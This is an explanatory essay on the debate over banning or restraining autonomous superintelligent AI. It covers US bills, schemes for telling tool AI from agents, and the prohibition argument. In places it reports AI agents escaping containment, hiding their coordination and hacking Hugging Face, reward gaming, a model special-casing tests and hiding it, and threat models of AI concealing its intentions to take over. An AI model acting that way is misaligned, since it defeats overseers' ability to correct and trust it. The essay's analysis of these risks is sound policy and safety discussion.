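# Whether autonomous superintelligent AI should be withheld or restrained

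## What the debate is about

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. No one has built it, but several companies intend to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites the founders of Safe Superintelligence Inc., whose one planned product is a safe superintelligence, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who has written that his company is beginning to aim beyond human-level AI, at superintelligence. The debate is over whether anyone should build such a system, particularly one that acts without waiting for a person's approval. For decades, a few mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers debated this mostly among themselves. By the end of 2026 the debate had reached the US Congress, where a bill to ban superintelligence is in committee, and the White House,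 where President Trump describes developing the technology as a race against China.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in requiring breadth. A single system that outperformed the best people at chip design, drug discovery, military planning and persuasion would be superintelligent. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is too narrow, because it can do nothing else.

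Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. It means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. A single system that could do the work of a competent accountant, programmer and paralegal would come close. Definitions vary, and Amadori and colleagues use the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (September 2026) still called AGI theoretical.

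Whether superintelligence means matching human ability or exceeding it affects which systems a law would ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence outright. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. By the time they unveiled the bill, the definition required that a system "exceeds" human ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both versions also cover any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

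Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had drafted a narrower definition a year earlier, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. To meet it, a system must operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could defeat human oversight. Sanders and Casar's definition would cover a highly intelligent system that could not act for long on its own, but Hawley and Blumenthal's would not.

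Autonomy is separate from ability. An autonomous AI system, or AI agent, chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal without a human approving each step. For example, an agent given a fault in a program finds the faulty file, rewrites it, runs the tests and submits the repair. Tool AI would propose the repair and leave the rest to the programmer, though the distinction is less clear in practice than in this example.

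Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers have to turn that intention into something a computer can measure, and the measure may not match the intention. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, recounts a well-known case in which developers trained an agent to compete in a racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race.

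Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else. When people try to stop it, it resists, because stopping would mean fewer paper clips. It probably wins, because it is much cleverer than they are.

Nothing of that kind has happened. But in July 2026, a group of more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the agents hiding their coordination and acknowledging to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI could still shut them down, so this was not loss of control in the sense given here. It would count as loss of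 control under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which a system operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Some disputes about whether AI has already escaped human control are really about which of these definitions to use.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. If a model takes a year to design and train a better one, its successor might take six months because it is more skilled at AI research, and the next might take three. The process is "full" when no human takes part. Most writers expect AGI to become superintelligence this way, because the skill and number of human researchers would no longer limit progress. Amadori and colleagues argue that if each generation speeds up the next, a small lead grows with time and a rival may never close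 it. Shortages of chips or energy could slow the process, unless the systems eased them by designing faster and more efficient chips.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind. Capability is awkward to write into a statute, so legislators tend to use compute instead, meaning the computing power that goes into a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold for an "advanced" system is more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. The House version of Sanders and Casar's bill starts at 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth as much, and adjusts the threshold yearly, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

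### Can, will and should

Can anyone build superintelligence? Will anyone? Should anyone? People often run these questions together, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Experts have long disagreed about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI. A Brookings commentary cites a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The commentary treated superintelligence as remote, partly because its writer saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. That reason is much weaker now. People debating restraint assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, since anyone certain that it is impossible would have no need for a ban and little reason to fear one.

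The moral question of whether anyone should build autonomous superintelligent AI is separate from the forecast of whether companies, armies or governments will. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for people to give up research on certain self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. But even if a technology is bound to arrive eventually, people's choices may still affect when it arrives, who builds it and what safeguards it has. As long as they do, inevitability doesn't settle what people should do.

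A more recent example keeps the two apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The first is a forecast that a halt would fail even if it were a good idea, and the second is a judgement that a halt would be a mistake even if it succeeded. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, evidence about whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre bears on the forecast, but not on whether faster medical progress is worth the danger.

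Amadori and colleagues classify experts by what they predict. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect whoever first develops sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Believers in the extinction doctrine think humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and die out or lose its power for good. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without upending the economic and geopolitical order. People who share a prediction can still favor different policies. Someone who expects the first builder to dominate the world may conclude that their own country has to win, or that all countries should agree not to build. The extinction doctrine leads most directly to prohibition, but even someone who believes it might think a ban is hopeless and work on safety research instead.

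A recommendation is of little use if nobody can carry it out. If a rival would build superintelligence whatever one country did, that country can choose only who builds it first and under what precautions. This is why so much of the argument about what people *should* do is about commercial pressure, military pressure and the inspection of data centres.

### Four answers

Some people want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, either permanently or until developers meet stated conditions. Others would build highly capable AI only as a tool, leaving each decision and action to a person. A third group would build superintelligence, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The rest would build it without special restraint because they think the benefits, or the harm of losing a race, outweigh the case for holding back.

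| Answer | What it would permit | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit it | AI below the level of superintelligence, including specialised systems for medicine and science | Developing or deploying superintelligence |
| Build only tools | Systems that supply answers, predictions or plans for a person to act on | Highly capable systems that act on their own |
| Build at a controlled pace | Ever more capable systems, autonomous ones included, as safety work catches up | Development that outruns safety work, and full recursive self-improvement |
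| Build without special restraint | Development and release at whatever speed developers choose | Only what the law already forbids, such as fraud or unauthorised hacking |

Actual proposals are messier than the table. The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics," such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call.

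Amodei wants legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The controlled-pace position would therefore also prohibit one method of building AI. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that no one could build AI safely. He therefore disagrees with the prohibitionists mainly about what the evidence shows now and who should bear the burden of proof. OpenAI's position is broadly similar. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, OpenAI has described raising the limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, whereas Sanders wants a fixed ceiling.

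Among major political figures, Trump comes closest to the position that superintelligence needs no special restraint. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said during the week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. His administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, but The Standard notes that it also contains measures against national security risks.

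### From an essay to a bill

The debate is usually traced to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition became the centre of the dispute. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, a mistaken forecast that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. Good wanted the machine built soon because he believed that human survival depended on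 it.

Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the opposite view in his 2000 magazine article. He worried that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control, and he argued that people should limit their pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited as a precedent that the United States had decided to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check for technologies with large commercial uses, an objection that recurs in later proposals.

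In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed it, including Elon Musk. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, but the laboratories did not pause.

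Legislators took up the cause in 2025 and 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025 would require developers to submit the largest models to a federal testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. The bill's findings reproduce a long passage of the 2023 letter and a later call by prominent researchers to prohibit superintelligence. The proposal for an outright ban followed in September.

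That bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that a day later Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The president opposes it, so it would still need either his signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

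### AI in late 2026

The AI systems under discussion can now carry out long tasks on their own, rather than only answering one question at a time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete without help by how long they would take a skilled human. Amadori and colleagues reported in 2025 that this length was doubling about every seven months. By May 2026 METR put it at 16 hours or more for tasks that the strongest model it had tested finished half the time, and warned that its tests were unreliable beyond that length. AI agents also write much of the code at the companies that develop them, including code for AI research. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". The developers say, however, that people still direct the research and that no system yet builds its successor without them.

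## How tool-like and autonomous AI are told apart

To permit AI that advises people but forbid highly capable AI that acts on its own, regulators or developers need a way to tell the two apart. The best-known attempt came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, when he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it benign goals. In a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute had neglected a safer kind of system, one without goals.

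Karnofsky's example of tool-like AI was Google Maps. It considers many routes between two places, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The software gains nothing if she accepts its suggestion, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick her.

### One different line

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by using their data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity, such as the number of patients a hospital treats. A tool then shows a person the action, its probable results and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could write calculation and execution as separate steps in most software, and could therefore leave out the execution.

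He had worked on the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. The exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) contains a two-line program. One line takes some data and a hypothetical action and predicts what would happen, and the other prints the prediction. Karnofsky argued that if the prediction method were as good as a human's, but ran on better hardware with more data, this would already seem to be AGI. It would never need permission to rewrite its own code or acquire more computers. A longer version from their discussions adds a search for the best action. In plain words, it runs like this:

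```
goal = what the user asked for
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = rate(outcome, goal)
    if this is the best score so far, remember the action
report(the best action)
```

The program's first line turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. The loop then takes one action at a time, predicts its outcome, scores that outcome and keeps the best action so far. The last line shows the best action to the user. If a programmer changes "report" to "execute" in that line, the tool becomes an agent.

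Tallinn pointed out that someone could produce the same effect without modifying the tool. He imagined a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends it. The predictor still only answers questions, but the two programs together form a lethal agent. The master program could also request improvements to the predictor's code and install them, which would start recursive self-improvement. Tallinn considered a powerful tool unstable because a reckless user or a simple bug could connect it to such a program.

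Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to take over the world. He also doubted that many people would want to let its output control actions directly. Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two, he wrote, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting. Later developments have weakened his argument, since companies have put driverless cars on public roads. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers now build many AI agents by placing a language model inside a larger program that acts on its output. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools, but that is a claim about demand and doesn't settle how to tell the two apart.

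### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. He allowed that the best design might be a planner that only makes suggestions and does not modify itself. But he argued that leaving out the last line of the program removes less of the danger than it seems to, because so much of the difficulty is in the other lines.

No computer can follow the instruction to go through each possible action for any serious problem, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route through a city. A planner needs shortcuts, so its answer depends on them as well as on the goal. For hard problems the shortcuts have to be ingenious. Mathematicians took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by studying the structure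 of the puzzle and writing new software for it. A planner meant to do better than humanity would likewise have to do original research and write its own programs internally before it reported anything.

Reporting a plan in a form that people can check is also difficult. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm by their own reasoning that the protein folds as predicted, and could then approve the plan only on trust.

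Requiring plans that people can understand doesn't fully solve the problem, because the program still needs a measure of a good explanation to choose among them. Yudkowsky feared that any simple measure would go wrong. If the program is designed to make accurate predictions, it may favour predictions that come true because people hear them. If it is designed to produce good outcomes, a useful falsehood may score better than the truth. Somebody still has to define "just make suggestions" mathematically.

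How much of this argument succeeds depends on how the program scores plans. If it rates each plan by what would happen were somebody to carry it out exactly, a persuasive write-up adds nothing to the score, and Karnofsky's comparison with a map holds. But if it rates each plan by what will happen once people have read it, a persuasive plan scores higher than a dull one because people are more likely to follow it.

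Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, explores the more worrying case with a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start carrying out this plan itself. People following a tool's list of steps would become suspicious and stop before the plan succeeded, so a tool that took this into account would instead propose plans that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent tool would be slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

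One reader objected that Armstrong had assumed a system whose workings nobody could inspect. The objection was reasonable in 2012, when engineers could still hope to build advanced AI out of parts they could inspect, but it is weaker now. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, explains that developers train neural networks by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, and cannot tell from those numbers what the network will do. This also weakens Karnofsky's version of the distinction, since a trained network contains no line of code where calculation stops and execution begins. The two can still be separated in the ordinary software around the network, which usually contains the command that sends an email or places an order. A programmer can remove that command.

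Yudkowsky's reply shows that human approval cannot replace alignment when a plan is beyond human understanding, but not that approval is worthless. People can still refuse a plainly terrible plan, and they can test many plans they don't fully understand. For example, biologists could try the cancer protein on cells and then on animals before giving it to anyone. The reply is strongest for the opaque, large and irreversible plans that people fear from superintelligence, and it has little bearing on Google Maps.

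### Later schemes

Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that computers reallocate their own memory and cars adjust their own fuel mixture without human approval. Since nobody proposes to ban such cars, acting without permission cannot be people's only concern, and later writers added other criteria.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes four types of advanced AI: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands. A tool, in Bostrom's sense, is software that doesn't pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is meant to be similar to a tool, explaining and predicting without goals of its own.

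Bostrom's tool and his oracle can look identical from outside because both produce only words, but they differ internally. An oracle may be a goal-directed system that can act only through its answers, so writers on oracles discuss how to confine them. Bostrom doubted that a powerful tool would remain a tool. According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of his book, he thought its internal search might find dangerous solutions or develop unplanned agent-like behaviour. The reading notes *From Superinelligence* also mention his "genies with a preview", which show the user the expected result before they act.

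In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested picturing advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single mind. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, with limited time and resources, and stops when it has delivered the result. Together the services could do everything expected of a superintelligent agent, including AI research, although none would have long-range aims. They may act on the world, but if Drexler is right, they are safe because their tasks are limited. But Tallinn's point applies here too, since a person or program that keeps ordering the next task supplies the long-range aim that each service lacks.

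Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, classifies AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks they can handle) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He regards a system that lacks one of the three as manageable. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a modest personal assistant might be general and autonomous but not especially intelligent, and a brilliant system that only answers questions is not autonomous. He would impose the heaviest legal liability on developers of systems that have all three properties to a high degree, a combination so far unique to humans. Because each property comes in degrees, a legislator who adopted his scheme would have to choose a threshold for each.

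Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face, grade systems by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. On the lowest of their five levels, the program prints what the model produces and does nothing else with it. On the next, the model's output selects between paths that programmers have written. Higher up, the model chooses which software function to run and with what inputs, and then whether to continue and what to do next. At the top it writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues call only the top level "fully autonomous", and argue that nobody should develop it. (Their middle level has the name "tool call", which refers to a model using a piece of software and has nothing to do with tool AI.)

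Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, borrow a simpler scale from a 1990 work on control systems. A system on level 1 achieves objectives that people set. On level 2 it also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and on level 3 it develops its own objectives. They reserve "fully autonomous" for a level 3 system without responsible human oversight. Of two identical level 3 systems, only the one without that oversight would therefore count as fully autonomous. They also think that an autonomous weapon on level 2 without such oversight is enough to threaten humanity's existence.

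In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, which changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as autonomy rises. They argue that developers choose this level, and that it need not rise with capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can do little more than calculations has a lot if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

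### Ending a hospital's drug shortages

Suppose a hospital keeps running out of an antibiotic and a sedative. Its staff could use the same AI model in four different ways to try to end the shortages.

A hospital could give an AI its drug stock records and a list of suppliers, and have it rank the options by cost and delivery date. The pharmacist would then pick one and phone the supplier. The hospital could instead let the pharmacist ask the AI anything, such as why a sedative runs out every March or which substitute is safe for children. It could have the AI prepare purchase orders and changes to the prescribing rules, and put each into effect once the pharmacist approves. Or it could let the AI watch the stock, place orders and change the rules by itself.

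| Scheme | Ranks options | Answers questions | Acts after approval | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Tool | Tool | Unclear: a person decides but the system executes | Agent |
| Bostrom | Tool or oracle, depending on its inner workings | Tool or oracle, likewise | Genie with a preview | Genie if the job ends, sovereign if it is open-ended |
| Drexler | Service | Service | Service | Service only if the task has limits |
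| Aguirre | Low autonomy | Low autonomy | Moderate autonomy | High autonomy, singled out only if also highly general and intelligent |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Simple processor | Simple processor, or tool call if it looks up records | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent, or fully autonomous if it writes and runs new code |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 or 2 | Level 2, or level 3 if it develops its own objectives |
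| Feng and colleagues | User as operator | User as operator | User as approver | User as observer |

Everyone treats the ranking system as tool-like or close to it. Karnofsky's two-step definition fails for the approval system, because the definition assumes that whoever makes the decision also carries it out. The pharmacist fits Feng and colleagues' approver role, because the system does the planning and the pharmacist only signs off the result. The pharmacist's approval doesn't by itself change the system's place on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, since the model still controls the same parts of the program.

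For Bostrom and Drexler, the wording of the order matters a great deal. "Refill the sedative by Friday" gives the unsupervised system a job that ends, but "Never let us run out again" is open-ended, and the system might hoard sedatives while neighbouring hospitals go short, or postpone operations to reduce demand. Adewumi and colleagues would probably still place it on level 2, because the hospital set the objective and the system is only pursuing it. A system can therefore do serious harm well below the top of their scale.

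A different difficulty with Aguirre's scheme is that regulators would have to decide whether to judge generality by the model or by the job it is doing. Buying drugs is a narrow job, which suggests that the unsupervised system is outside the combination he warns about. But the same model also answers any question the pharmacist thinks of, so it is general.

The safety of the approval system also depends on how carefully the approver checks each request. A pharmacist who reads 10 orders a day can notice that one of them is ten times too large. If the system prepares 600 orders a day, she will probably start approving them in batches, and the system will then work much like the unsupervised one. A second AI system could even be the approver, since Feng and colleagues define a user as any human or AI that makes the initial request.

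### A coding agent in 2026

A programmer asks a coding agent to repair a fault in a shop's payment system and goes to lunch. The agent tries changes in a sealed-off copy of the system until one passes the tests, and a colleague reviews the repair before it goes live.

Under Karnofsky's definition, the AI is an agent within the copy, because it executes code there without asking. It is a tool with respect to the shop's customers, because a person decides whether the repair reaches them. Both descriptions are right, since the classification depends on which actions are counted. Bostrom would call the AI a genie, because it carries out a command and then waits for another. Drexler would call it a service with a bounded task.

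The sharpest disagreement is between Mitchell and colleagues and Aguirre, over AI that writes and runs code. Mitchell and colleagues say nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which their table of levels defines as agents that write and run new code. Aguirre's table lists "advanced coding assistants" as an example of Tool AI, which he wants people to build. A coding assistant that writes and runs new code could therefore be forbidden under one proposal and encouraged under the other, although both aim to keep humans in control.

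Part of the conflict comes from loose definitions. Elsewhere in their paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". A sealed-off copy of the system is a constraint, so by that wording the agent is not fully autonomous as long as it stays confined to the copy. Aguirre's categories are similarly ambiguous. In March 2025 he suggested that a model of that time, with added software, might already work at expert level in programming with significant but limited autonomy. His table puts that in a separate category, much nearer to full AGI. A 2026 agent that runs on a general-purpose model and works for hours fits that category better than it fits the word "assistant".

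Adewumi and colleagues would put the agent on level 2, since the programmer set the objective and the agent adapts when a test fails. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent's level depends on how she has set it up. If it needs her approval for each command, it has little autonomy and she is close to an operator. If it works alone and needs approval only for steps with serious consequences, she is an approver. If it runs unattended and she can only watch or switch it off, she is an observer. She might switch between these roles in a single morning by changing the agent's settings.

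### Design, permission or degree

In the software Karnofsky had in mind, the programmer made a system an agent by writing an execution step, or a tool by leaving that step out. With AI built on trained models, the difference is mostly in what the system is permitted to do. The hospital's four systems use the same model but differ in what it can access and whose consent it needs. Permission comes in degrees, because a user can approve every action, every tenth action or only the overall plan, and can set a budget of $500 or $5 million.

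Design still matters. Developers can choose whether to train a model to pursue goals through long tasks, and changing a setting does not undo that choice. They can also influence whether a system is designed to give correct advice or advice that people will accept. Yudkowsky and Armstrong worry about these design choices, and withholding a system's permission to act does not address their worries.

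A law that permits tools and forbids autonomous systems would therefore have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself. It would need to specify which actions require human approval and how much the approver must be able to understand. Otherwise, developers could comply on paper while their systems still acted autonomously. For example, Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence depends on long autonomous operation, so a developer might argue that a system with an hourly confirmation button falls outside it. Sanders and Casar's clause on disempowering humanity covers only systems that can both plan to do so and carry out the plan. A pure planner would not meet that requirement unless someone added Tallinn's master program to carry out its plans.

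Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body should issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. Behavior is the right thing to certify because it depends on the whole system, including the agent's permissions, and not only on the model. But a certificate would be out of date as soon as someone gave the agent new permissions, so inspectors would have to keep checking.

Mistakenly letting a weak system act on its own hardly matters. A hospital that lets its ordering software order without approval ends up with too many antibiotics. For a superintelligent planner, the step from tool to agent could be a few lines of code, which a thief or a careless employee could write. A tool-only law would then have to keep the model away from anyone who might add those lines, or forbid planners above some level of ability even if they only give advice, which would be close to a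 ban on superintelligence.

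## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

The best-known argument for a ban is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute now calls itself. The two men believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, every person on Earth will die. Their argument has four premises:

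1. Superintelligence is reachable, because nothing in physics or biology makes human intelligence the maximum.
2. Present training methods do not let developers choose a system's goals.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would overpower the people overseeing it.
4. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

Advocates of a prohibition argue that a superintelligent AI would kill people, even without hating them, by taking the land, energy and materials they need to live. Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paper clips illustrates this danger. The advocates want every country to stop developing superintelligence, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an international agreement for this purpose.

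### The four premises

Few AI researchers think that superintelligence is physically impossible. Brains are made of slow cells and must fit inside a skull, while engineers can make computers faster and larger and can copy a trained system thousands of times. The serious doubt is about how to build it, since most of the researchers surveyed in March 2025 did not expect scaling up current approaches to be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they are predicting where AI development leads, not when or how it gets there. That answer defends their premise but weakens the case for acting quickly. If superintelligence needs a breakthrough that is 50 years away, governments may have time to see what it looks like before they ban anything.

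The argument depends mostly on the claim about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted", because developers adjust a network's numbers until its outputs score well and never write down its goals. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. A taste for sugar helped because sweet food contained energy. But people today use contraception and drink calorie-free sweetened drinks.

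Critics reply that evolution is a poor comparison because it has no foresight, and that AI developers are more like dog breeders. Breeders know which traits they want, stop breeding from animals that bite, and end up with dogs that are mostly friendly to people. Developers likewise test their models and retrain the ones that misbehave, and today's assistants mostly do what users ask.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers do not get what they want even now. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. On some programming problems, the model wrote code that just returned the answers the tests were checking for, which nobody at Anthropic had asked it to do, and users complained that it hid this from them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards any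 cheating that goes unnoticed, and so produces models that cheat when they can get away with it. They also expect models to behave more like agents as developers train them on harder problems.

Such cases are good evidence that developers' control over goals is imperfect, but the book's argument depends on the stronger claim that it is imperfect enough for everyone to die. A system that sometimes cheats on tests but otherwise avoids harming people would be only a nuisance. Yudkowsky and Soares think that very few of the goals a system might acquire leave room for human beings, so goals slightly different from the intended ones would be as deadly as very different ones. Their critics think that training on human writing and human approval makes some regard for people much more likely than Yudkowsky and Soares assume. Experiments on existing models can't settle the matter, because none of those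 models has been powerful enough to do without people.

A system with terrible goals might still lose a conflict with humanity, because a program in a data centre depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a biology experiment can take weeks however clever the experimenter is. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system with an internet connection could earn or steal money, hire people who didn't know who they were working for, and hide its intentions until it no longer needed anyone. They don't claim to know the details, but they expect the system to win, just as someone playing a top chess program can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves.

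But in chess both sides start with the same pieces. An ordinary club player with a full set will beat a program that has only a king and two pawns. A lot therefore depends on how much money, computing power and machinery people give a system access to before they notice anything wrong. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had enough of these resources to break into another company, but not enough to stop OpenAI from shutting them down.

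The claim that nobody could correct the mistake goes against most engineering experience. Investigators found out why early airliners crashed, and flying became safe. Many AI researchers expect to learn in the same way from the faults of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they cannot reach it after launch, and conditions in space never quite match those in the laboratory. Similarly, an AI system too weak to overpower anyone has little to gain by trying, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. This reply is convincing if capability jumps, as it might under full recursive self-improvement. If capability rises slowly across many rival systems, developers will have more chances to notice faults while they can still fix them.

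### A ban without certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of disaster, but few others are. A reader who finds each premise plausible should be less confident in the conclusion than in any one premise, because all four have to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 56% each, the result is about 10%.

Even a 10% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone may be enough to justify a ban. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports Sanders and Casar's bill without claiming that disaster is likely. He said in a statement reported by the Los Angeles Times that superintelligence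 could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

The case for a ban also depends on how many lives superintelligence could save. With eight billion people alive, a 10% risk of killing everyone equals 800 million deaths on average. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so if superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths, a ban lasting more than about 13 years would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Supporters of a ban can answer that nobody has shown that superintelligence would end death, that less powerful AI could bring much of the medical progress, and that extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Someone who cares about those generations would probably accept a very long delay to avoid a 10% risk, but someone who counts only people alive today may not.

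A patient with a failing heart may choose an operation with a 10% risk of death because she would probably die sooner without it. But a surgeon who operated on her against her will would be committing a crime, even if the operation succeeded. According to the argument from consent, AI companies are like that surgeon because they impose a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. Anthony Aguirre said in a Future of Life Institute press release, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

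This argument does not depend on how likely extinction is. It applies equally to changes that people would survive, such as losing their livelihoods or their say in how their country is run. Its weakness is that nobody asked the public about electricity or the internet either. Requiring everyone to agree would prevent anything new, so consent has to mean something like majority support or the decision of an elected government. These can conflict. Trump, who won an election, told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* observes that he seemed unaware that the word has a specific meaning. He was proposing it as a new name for AI in general.

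### The Statement on Superintelligence

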